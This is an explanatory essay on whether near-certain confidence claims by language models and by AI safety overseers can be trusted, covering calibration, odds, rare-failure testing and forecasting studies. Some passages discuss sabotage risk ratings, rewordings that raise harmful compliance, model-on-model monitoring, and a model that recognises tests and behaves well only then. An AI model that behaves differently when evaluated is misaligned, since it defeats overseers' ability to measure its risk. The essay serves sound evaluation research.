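# Can Language Models and Their Overseers Be Trusted When They Claim Near Certainty?

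## What stated confidence means and why the extremes differ

Stated confidence is the probability that a person or a language model gives, in words or numbers, that a claim is true. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) used a prompt that requests the model's best guess and a number from 0.0 to 1.0 for how likely that guess is to be right. If the question is what the capital of Australia is, the model might output "Canberra" followed by "0.99", which is a stated confidence of 99%.

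People who judge the safety of these models make similar claims, usually in words rather than numbers. In February, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, issued its *Risk Report* (2026), which rates the catastrophic risk from sabotage as "very low but not negligible". Sabotage here means that a model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's reasoning about the model concerned, Claude Opus 4.6, and agreed with the rating but found fault with parts of the argument.

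An overseer is a person or body that judges whether a model is safe to use or release. Overseers include Anthropic's own staff and external organizations such as METR. Internal and external overseers often review the same document. For example, Anthropic gave the unredacted text of its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the later model Claude Mythos Preview, to an internal Stress-Testing Team and planned to show it to some external reviewers. Overseers may present their reasoning as a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.

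The model's 0.99 is about a fact that anyone can look up, while the developer's rating is about an event that has not happened. Both put nearly all of the probability on one side, and both can be too extreme.

### Stated confidence and token probability

A language model computes probabilities even when no one asks how confident it is, because developers train it to predict text. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After a very large number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text plausibly.

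Preference training comes afterwards. People compare answers and mark which is better, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Token probability is the probability that the model's output layer assigns to a piece of text. For an answer of several tokens it is a product, in which each factor takes account of the prompt and of the tokens already written:

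p(answer | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.80 and 0.99. Their product is about 0.71. Long answers get small products simply because they are long, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which here is the cube root of the product, about 0.89. The same answer now has two scores, and neither is by itself the probability that the answer is true.

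Token probability can differ from the chance that an answer is true for two reasons. First, a model can word the same correct answer as "Canberra", "It's Canberra" or "The capital is Canberra", which splits the probability among them. Second, token probability depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang stress that the same words can receive a different probability after a bare question than after a prompt that also asks for a confidence figure.

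Stated confidence has a different weakness because it is itself generated text. A model could write "0.99" when that string had a token probability of 40% and "0.95" had 35%, and the reader would see only "0.99". *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, is sceptical of such figures on the grounds that the model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right when they do. This is a reason to check the figures against a track record, but it doesn't show they are worthless, since a number can carry information whatever produced it.

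Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, also treat hedging and refusals to answer as signs of confidence. They note that users, and the software agents that act on a model's output, normally see only the text. Token probabilities are useful to researchers who have access to them, but someone deciding whether to act on an answer will usually have only the wording and the stated number.

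### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of claims at that confidence that are true. If a model gives 80% to each of a thousand answers, about 800 of them should be right. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, write the condition for perfect calibration as

Pr(correct | stated confidence = t) = t, for every t from 0 to 1.

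Calibration is a property of a collection of claims. A single answer given with 99% confidence may be right or wrong, and either result is compatible with good calibration. A model can also be calibrated without knowing much. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always states 0.7 and is correct 70% of the time, which is perfectly calibrated even though nobody can tell in advance which answers will be wrong. A calibrated speaker who says "99%" must be wrong about once in a hundred times, so a speaker who is never wrong at that level should have stated a higher confidence.

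To check calibration, researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. Here are invented figures for 1,000 answers.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 50 | 55% | 54% | 1 |
| 60–69% | 100 | 65% | 63% | 2 |
| 70–79% | 150 | 75% | 72% | 3 |
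| 80–89% | 200 | 85% | 80% | 5 |
| 90–100% | 500 | 97% | 90% | 7 |

A reliability diagram plots these bins, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share correct on the vertical axis. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. All five points in this example fall below it, so the model is overconfident in every bin.

Expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each:

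ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

For the table this comes to 0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.20 × 5 + 0.50 × 7 = 5.2 percentage points, or 0.052. The number is convenient, but because it is an average, it can stay small even when the claims nearest to 100% are much less accurate than stated. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the average can even be zero for a model that states its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, right or wrong.

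The last row of the table is the top bin, the group of answers with the highest stated confidence. Its gap is only seven points, but the model made more than three times as many errors as its confidence implied. An average confidence of 97% implies 15 errors in 500 answers, and the model made 50. Stating probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than the record supports is called overextremity. It also occurs at the bottom of the scale, as when a forecaster gives each of a hundred possible accidents a 2% chance and eight of them happen. Errors at this end matter most when an overseer calls a risk very low.

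### Odds

Odds show more clearly than percentages how much a claim near the top of the confidence scale asserts. The odds of a claim are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, P ÷ (1 − P), so 90% is 9 to 1, 99% is 99 to 1 and 99.9% is 999 to 1.

In an essay for the blog *Rationally Speaking*, Pollock (2011) imagines two jurors, one 90% sure that a defendant is guilty and the other 99% sure. Pollock thinks they should still be arguing, even though they seem to agree. In odds, their confidence is 9 to 1 and 99 to 1. The first juror expects to convict an innocent person in one such case out of ten, and the second in one out of a hundred.

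Going from 90% to 99% confidence cuts the claimed error rate tenfold, and so does going from 99% to 99.9%, even though the first step adds nine percentage points and the second adds less than one. For a system that answers a million questions a day, these confidence levels imply 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000 wrong answers a day. Scoring rules, which grade stated probabilities against what happened, differ a good deal in how heavily they penalise mistakes made at such high confidence.

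Odds also give a measure of how much evidence a claim needs. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives, takes a simple form in odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Moving from 50% confidence (odds of 1 to 1) to 90% (9 to 1) takes evidence with a ratio of 9, and moving from 90% to 99% (99 to 1) takes a ratio of 11. The nine points from 90% to 99% therefore need slightly stronger evidence than the forty from 50% to 90%, and reaching 99.9% takes a further ratio of about 10. *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares 0.9999 and 0.99999, which are closer together as probabilities than 0.502 and 0.503 but correspond to odds of 9,999 to 1 and 99,999 to 1.

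Giving a statement a probability of 0% is the same as giving its negation 100%, so someone who calls a catastrophe impossible is claiming certainty that it will not happen. Likewise, a developer who puts a risk at one in a thousand is stating 99.9% confidence that the harm will not occur, and the discussion of odds above applies to that figure.

A rating in words doesn't specify the odds. "Very low" could describe a one in a thousand chance of harm or a one in a million chance, which correspond to 99.9% and 99.9999% confidence that no harm will come. These percentages differ by less than a tenth of a point, but the odds against harm are about a thousand times higher at 99.9999%, so that claim needs correspondingly stronger evidence.

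### Why exactly 0% and 100% are different

Between 99% and 99.99% the difference is one of degree. At exactly 100% something else happens, because no evidence can lower the figure. Write H for the claim and E for any evidence that H does not strictly exclude. If someone begins with P(H) = 1, the probability that H is false is 0, and Bayes' rule gives

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × 1 ÷ [P(E | H) × 1 + P(E | not H) × 0] = 1.

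If P(H) = 1, the evidence cancels out of Bayes' rule and the result stays at 1. If P(H) = 0, the numerator is zero, so the result is 0 however strongly the evidence favours H. If someone is certain of H and then sees evidence that H rules out, the rule gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

Suppose a model answers a question, and we then find evidence, such as an entry in a good reference book, that is 1,000 times more likely if the answer is wrong than if it is right. How confident the model should still be depends heavily on how confident it was at first.

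| Confidence before | Odds before | Claimed error rate | Confidence after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 1 in 10 | 0.9% |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 to 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 100% | infinite | none | 100% |

The claim held at 99.99% is still likely to be true after one piece of contrary evidence this strong. A second piece, independent and equally strong, would lower its probability to about 1%. The claim held at 100% would stay at 100% however much of this evidence accumulated.

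Yudkowsky concludes that 0 and 1 should not count as probabilities, since certainty corresponds to infinite odds and would take infinitely strong evidence to reach. Most mathematicians would not go that far. The standard theory needs both numbers, because the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1, and "it will rain or it will not" has probability 1. Pollock would stay just below 100% even for 1 + 1 = 2, because the mind doing the arithmetic is fallible. A reader of the essay objected that necessary truths have probability 1 by definition. For most purposes this dispute does not need to be settled, because whether a model's answer is correct and whether a system will cause harm are rarely matters of pure logic, and even with a mathematical proof someone may have misread a step.

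People also say "100%" without meaning infinite odds, and Pollock advises against taking them literally. Rounding to the nearest whole number can turn 99.5%, which is only 199 to 1, into 100%. A speaker who claims 100% and later backs down in the face of evidence cannot have held a literal probability of 1, because evidence would not have changed it. Anyone relying on the claim cannot tell from "100%" which odds the speaker did hold. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) sorts stated confidence into ten equal bins below 1.0 and adds an eleventh for answers at exactly 1.0, so that claims of absolute certainty are assessed separately.

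The same arithmetic applies to overseers. An overseer who gave a risk a probability of zero could learn nothing from an accident or a near miss. One who called the risk "very low but not negligible" could still revise the estimate, as Anthropic has since done. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that in August 2026 the company raised its broad rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

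## How many trials a claim of near certainty needs

A stated confidence of 99.9% implies one error in a thousand answers. Checking it takes many answers, because a run of 100 will probably contain no errors whether the true rate is one in a thousand or one in two hundred. An overseer who calls a risk very low after a series of tests without failures has the same problem.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, and one trial has no bearing on the next. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes, so we can ask how large p must be for a clean run to happen only 5% of the time:

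(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this rule whenever someone reports an operation with no complications so far. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), for small medical trials. For 30 trials, the exact bound is 9.5%, while the rule of three gives 10%.

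| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed (approx.) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 30 |
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 |
| One in a million | 3 million |

If a model gives 30 of its answers on a benchmark at 99% confidence and gets all 30 right, its true error rate at that confidence level could still be near 10%, ten times what 99% implies. A model that is wrong 5% of the time would get 30 in a row right about once in five attempts.

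The table assumes no failures. With a single failure, the 3 becomes about 4.7, so ruling out a 1% error rate takes roughly 470 answers instead of 300. A model can therefore easily fail the test even when its claim is true. A model that is wrong once in a thousand times will make three errors, on average, in 3,000 answers, and has only a 5% chance of making none. To have a 90% chance of making none, it would need an error rate of about one in 28,000.

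The bound is the highest rate that remains plausible after a run with no failures, not an estimate of the true rate, which may be far lower. Drug companies use the rule for side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make these side effects look more common than they are.

### Why expected calibration error misses the problem

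Expected calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy in percentage points, so near 100% a small gap can mean many times more errors than expected. A model that answers every question with 99.9% confidence and is right 99% of the time has an expected calibration error of |0.990 − 0.999| = 0.009. That would look excellent in a results table, but the model is wrong ten times as often as its confidence implies. A model that answers every question with 60% confidence and is right 65% of the time scores 0.05, more than five times worse, even though it makes fewer errors than its confidence implies.

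Wide bins can hide even more miscalibration. Suppose the 90–100% bin holds 100 answers at 91% confidence, of which 95 are right, and 400 answers at 99.9%, of which 396 are right. The average confidence in the bin is 98.1% and the share correct is 98.2%. The gap is only about a tenth of a point because underconfidence at 91% offsets overconfidence at 99.9%, where there are ten times as many errors as the stated confidence implies. Michael and colleagues avoid this mixing at the very top by putting answers with a confidence of exactly 1.0 in a separate bin.

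A more informative test is to count the errors at the highest confidence level and compare them with the number the claim implies. In 1,000 answers given at 99.9% confidence, we'd expect one error. A model that is right 99% of the time would make about ten, which is far too many to be chance. But with only 100 answers, the same model would make no errors more than a third of the time, and then nobody could tell it from a well-calibrated one.

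### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers met this problem long before language models. The usual requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether testing could ever show that a program meets it. They assumed that the program fails at some constant but unknown rate and that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. For an observer with no prior knowledge (in their model, one who treats all failure rates as equally plausible), the chance that it survives another t hours is

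t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer has an even chance of seeing another 1,000 and about one chance in a thousand of seeing another million. To have an even chance of seeing a billion more, the observer would need a billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 114,000 years.

Butler and Finelli, at NASA's Langley Research Center, came to the same conclusion that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight corresponds to an average of ten billion hours between failures. On average, the first failure would take more than a million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies tested side by side.

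Finding and fixing bugs doesn't remove the need for long testing. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers find the common faults early and are left with the rare ones. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired program requires another long run without failures. Retraining a language model after a failure raises the same problem, since the earlier successful results came from a different model.

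Redundancy can reduce the testing that a claim of near certainty needs, but only if the redundant parts fail independently. If three separately written versions of a program vote, and each fails once in a million executions, then two will fail together about three times in a trillion if their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli show why nobody can verify that independence. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and pairs failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. The engineers would then assume independence, which predicts one joint failure in ten billion hours, and conclude that the system was hundreds of times safer than it is. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than independence would predict. A developer who uses one language model to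 monitor another can multiply their failure rates only if the two fail independently.

These results need adjusting for language models, because a developer can run thousands of identical copies of a chatbot at once and a short answer takes seconds, whereas flight software runs in real time. A large developer can afford to run three million test prompts, so it can reach a bound of one in a million for short exchanges. A bound of one in a billion would take three billion prompts. Tests of long tasks with software tools cost much more per trial. Someone or something also has to judge each result, and Butler and Finelli point out that this often takes longer than running the program.

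Some regulators responded by limiting the reliability that anyone could claim for software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that never let designers assume a failure probability below one in 10,000 for safety-critical software, so plants had to rely on separate safety mechanisms to reduce the risk further. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 also reflects the view that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

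### What a prior adds

People who believe that a system is safer than its tests alone can show are relying on something else, such as its design or the record of similar systems. In Bayesian terms, this informs their prior, the probability they assigned before the tests. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how strong the prior must be for a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing to have even odds of surviving a million hours. Before any testing, one prior that reaches this target already gives the program a 45.8% chance of lasting that long, and the 1,000 hours without failure raise it to 50%. The other priors they tried started even closer to 50%.

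The odds form of Bayes' rule shows why the tests contribute so little. A thousand trials without a failure are about 2.7 times as likely if the failure rate is one in a million as if it is one in a thousand. The likelihood ratio between one in a million and one in 100,000 is only 1.01, so someone who was unsure which of those two rates was right would still be unsure after the tests.

A good track record gives only limited support for a claim of near certainty. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who started with no view about its success rate should give the next attempt a (n + 1)/(n + 2) probability of success. After ten successes, that is 92%. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is too optimistic, because the next product may differ from the earlier ones in important ways. The same caution applies to the argument that a developer's new model is safe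 because its earlier ones were.

There is also no neutral prior to fall back on. After 300 clean trials, a flat prior gives an expected failure rate of 0.33%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard way to represent ignorance, gives 0.17%. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) recommend using an informative prior and stating it openly. They also warn that a deliberately cautious figure, such as a 95% upper bound, can backfire when someone uses it in a later decision. I expect few current safety reports follow this advice.

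An overseer who followed the advice would publish the probability they assigned before the tests, so that readers could see how much the tests changed it.

### More uses than tests

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 million questions a day and fails dangerously on one in a million, or 100 a day. A developer who ran 100,000 tests before release would have had a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous failures. Even three million clean tests would show, with 95% confidence, only that the expected number of failures is at most 100 a day. Lowering that limit to one a day would take 300 million clean tests, as many as three days of real use. In general, limiting expected failures to one at that confidence level takes three times as many clean tests as there will be uses. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) accordingly expect behaviour that developers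 never saw in testing to become prominent after release.

Language models add a complication because they can answer the same question differently each time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most likely answer to each. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them. These are small models, and the figures for the largest ones may be quite different, but a test that takes one answer per request would miss this kind of failure in any model.

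Angell and colleagues get around the shortage of failures by making them more common. They alter the model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version, sample answers from it, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and the original is a thousand times less likely to produce each of those answers, the estimate for the original is one in 10,000. This method, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's weights, and any mistakes by the model that judges which answers are harmful will affect the estimate.

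The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs no such access. It breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those produces a very long answer, and one in ten of those produces an extremely long one, the last has a probability of one in a thousand, and each step is common enough to measure. Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models give excessively long answers. They drew the prompts from an artificial distribution, and they caution that the results are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

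### Extrapolating from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a test without failures still shows how close the model came to failing. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model responds with the harmful behaviour, which they call the elicitation probability. A query might have an elicitation probability of 1% even though the model refused the one time a tester tried it.

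Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and look at the highest scores. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events such as record floods, suggests that the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer queries. The invented figures below illustrate this for a test of 1,000 queries; the last two rows are extrapolated.

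| Share of queries scoring at least this high | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

In their main experiment on misuse, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries about dangerous chemicals and biological agents to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Jones and colleagues' forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same set of forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. So the method is usually informative but occasionally very wrong,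 which is a problem when a single bad query could be catastrophic.

Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation to calculate. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key piece of information, the average error was much lower, at 0.17 orders of magnitude. All the experiments drew test queries and later queries from the same source, and none extrapolated more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, while going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses would require extrapolating six.

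Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. They trace such failures to the assumptions that the line stays straight beyond the test data and that the tests include the kinds of query that cause the worst results. If one prompt in a hundred million is of a dangerous kind, ten billion uses will include about a hundred such prompts, but a million tests will probably include none, and the line will describe only the harmless ones.

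Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst cases fall closer to the forecast line. The training cut the squared forecast error about sixtyfold in a game they built around a secret password, but only about threefold on the real toxic prompts. They acknowledge that a model trained to lower a risk score may do so without becoming safer.

### When a clean test record misleads

The rule of three assumes independent trials, and a set of 3,000 prompts may contain far fewer than 3,000. Suppose a developer writes 100 templates and fills in each one 30 ways. If the model treats all versions of a template alike, the set provides only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.1%. But a model can also respond very differently to different versions of a prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to trick anyone. For one request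 to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 28% in the worst of 25 rewordings. Testing one wording thousands of times would therefore have revealed almost nothing about the others.

Tests also have to resemble actual use. Littlewood and Strigini said that any prediction from test data depends on this, and noted that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues write in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) that most safety evaluations of language models cover too little, are unrepresentative and are recognisable as tests. Their team at OpenAI instead takes real conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed, and has the new model write the next reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI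 models will fail* reports that 92% of the time, this method correctly predicted whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common. The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that the predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and some by a factor of about ten.

That is good accuracy for misbehaviour common enough to count, but it isn't enough to measure the rarest failures. The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations across several models. Even if all of them had tested a single model and shown no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 2.3 per million, which allows up to 230 failures a day at 100 million daily uses. Past conversations also can't represent uses that people invent after release, or attackers who adapt to the new model.

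A clean trial counts fully as evidence only if whoever judges it would have noticed a failure. If the judge misses half of all failures at random, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles. The bound can rise further if the model recognises tests. If a model detects nine in ten tests and behaves well whenever it does, only 300 of 3,000 clean trials show how it behaves in use, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it detects every test, the clean record places no limit on its failure rate in use, however many trials the developer adds.

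## How often models are right when they say they are nearly certain

When language models state 90% confidence or more, their error rate is usually higher than that confidence implies, but the size of the gap varies widely. On one set of logic puzzles, models that averaged 98% confidence were wrong about 3% of the time. A small model answering trivia averaged nearly 99% confidence and was wrong about 70% of the time. Most of the groups of confident answers are small, so they provide limited evidence about claims of 99% or higher.

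### Forecasts of real events

Forecasts make a good test because a model can't have memorised an outcome from after its training data ends. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, drew 300 questions settled in October and November 2025 from Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on sports, politics and other events. Five models answered each question yes or no and rated their confidence in "yes" from 0 to 100. The prompt told them to be calibrated.

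Two of the KalshiBench results seem at first to contradict each other. Nel reports that the models were wrong between 15% and 32% of the time when their confidence was above 90%. But a table that sorts the forecasts into bins shows GPT-5.2 with an accuracy of only 33.7% in the 90% to 100% bin, which would mean it was wrong about two times in three.

The "accuracy" column in that table actually shows how often the event happened. Multiplying GPT-5.2's figure in each bin by the number of forecasts in that bin and adding up the results gives 121. That is the number of questions that resolved "yes", whereas GPT-5.2 answered 196 questions correctly.

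That would still be the right column for a model that gave its confidence in "yes", as the prompt asked. But GPT-5.2 must have been rating its confidence in its own answer, because it answered "no" 231 times and gave a number below 50 only once. When it answered "no" with 95% confidence and the event didn't happen, the bin table counted a correct answer as a failed forecast. Three of the other models also seem to have rated their own answers on many questions.

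| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Events that happened, 90–100% bin | Wrong answers above 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 70.0% of 20 | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 30.8% of 39 | 14.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 37.7% of 61 | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 33.7% of 104 | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 46.2% of 39 | 32.4% |

The last column is therefore the better guide, and it still shows overconfidence, since a calibrated model would be wrong less than 10% of the time at that level. Nel doesn't give the number of answers behind these percentages. Claude's 20.8% can't describe only the 20 forecasts in its top bin, where the error rate would have to be a multiple of 5%, so it probably includes confident "no" answers too. The mix-up also undermines one of the paper's main conclusions, that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.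 That conclusion is based on GPT-5.2's expected calibration error of 0.395, which compares its confidence in its own answers with how often the answer was "yes".

Claude Opus 4.5 mostly followed the instruction, so its bins mean roughly what they appear to mean. It gave the 20 events in its top bin an average probability of 94.6%, and 14 of them happened. If those probabilities had been accurate, there would have been about one miss instead of six. The sample is small, but chance alone would rarely produce so many misses.

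*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a larger forecasting study, had more favourable results. It scored models on 1,367 events. OpenAI's o3 often gave probabilities below 10% or above 90%, and it was almost always right when it did. The stronger models had expected calibration errors of 0.05 or less, and all the models were better calibrated than the market prices used for comparison. The mix of questions may explain part of the difference from KalshiBench. Some events are nearly settled well before they officially resolve, and a test with many of these will make extreme forecasts look good.

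### Ranges that should almost never miss

A model can also express near certainty by giving a range. If it gives 99% intervals for a hundred quantities, about 99 of them should contain the true value. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested this with FermiEval, a set of rough estimation questions from the Science Olympiad competition. The models answered with two whole numbers, L and U, meaning they were 99% confident the true value lay between 10^L and 10^U.

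One question is how much force acts on a tennis ball served at 120 mph. The ball weighs about 58 grams and leaves the racket at about 54 metres per second, so it gains about 3.1 kg·m/s of momentum. If it touches the strings for five milliseconds, the average force is 3.1 ÷ 0.005, or about 600 newtons. The nearest power of ten is 10³, so the recorded answer is 3.

The contact time is the hardest part to estimate. A model that assumed 50 milliseconds would get about 60 newtons and might give a range from 10^1 to 10^2, which excludes the correct value. One that accounted for uncertainty in the contact time might answer 10^1 to 10^4, which is vague but correct.

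Epstein and colleagues asked small commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI questions like this. On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the recorded answer about 65% of the time, so they missed roughly 35 times as often as 99% confidence implies. Asking for higher confidence barely changed the result. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the answer 63% of the time when the prompt asked for 90% confidence, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%.

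Epstein and colleagues suggest this happens because models leave out the tails of the probability distributions their knowledge implies. In their theory, a model's interval on each query is based on only part of the distribution, containing a share β of the total probability, as if that part were the whole. A 99% interval then covers 99% of that part, or 0.99 × β of the full distribution. With β = 0.65, intervals at 90%, 95% and 99% would contain the truth 59%, 62% and 64% of the time, which is close to GPT-4o-mini's results.

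If the slice moves at random from one query to the next, asking the same question many times and combining the most extreme lower and upper bounds could recover the missing tails. Epstein and colleagues prove that this works if their assumption is true, but the proof doesn't show that models behave this way. Flat coverage would also appear if models had learned to write intervals of a familiar width, whatever confidence level the prompt specified.

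Some of the recorded answers are doubtful too. One is that about 10^13 pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The state has an area of about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny is 19 millimetres across, so the number is closer to 3 or 4 × 10^14. Errors like this make models look worse than they are, but they would have to affect about a third of the questions to explain the whole shortfall. That seems unlikely, because intervals built from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities contained the recorded answer 90% of the time.

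Epstein and colleagues restored the coverage with a simple correction called conformal prediction. They took 500 questions with known answers, measured how far each answer fell outside the model's interval, and found a margin large enough to cover 99% of them. They then widened every new interval by that margin. The new intervals contained the answer about 99% of the time, and a score that penalises both width and misses improved by 59%. The method adds the same margin to easy and hard questions. It makes the 99% claim accurate on average for questions like the ones used to set the margin, but it doesn't help the model identify which of its estimates are unreliable.

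### Why 99% means different things on hard and easy questions

Difficulty accounts for much of the variation between tests. In a study with a preregistered analysis, Michael and colleagues gave 11 models six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. But they were overconfident on the hard sets and underconfident on the easy ones. Psychologists had already found this pattern, known as the hard-easy effect, in people.

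The usual question sets differ from one another in many ways besides difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, where they could vary difficulty alone. A typical question gives a person's sex and a minimum age, and asks, for example, how old an American man who has lived to at least 25 will be when he dies. The model gives its best guess and its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age at death. US life tables give the actual probability that the guess is that close.

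With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their actual chance of being right was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and their chance of being right was 92.0%. From the hardest version to the easiest, the chance of being right rose by 82 percentage points, while stated confidence rose by only 46. Some models had clearly memorised the life tables, but the effect remained when Michael and colleagues kept only the answers that showed no sign of this.

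If stated confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it will change less than accuracy does as questions get harder, so it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. This can happen without vanity or any other motive. The problem is smaller in better models. The correlation between stated confidence and the actual probability was 0.94 for the five models trained to reason at length before answering and 0.48 for the other six.

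The hard-easy effect means that a benchmark's overall figure depends on its mix of questions. With more hard questions, the same 11 models would have shown a gap larger than nine points, and with enough easy ones they would have appeared underconfident. The error rate of a single model's 99% claims also varies with the difficulty of the questions. The figures below, from the same study, are averages over whole question sets on which a model was nearly certain most of the time.

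| Model | Questions | Average stated confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86 logic puzzles from the LSAT, a law school entrance exam | 98.0% | 96.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | The same 86 puzzles | 99.7% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2,503 true-or-false trivia questions (BoolQ) | 99.4% | 84.9% |
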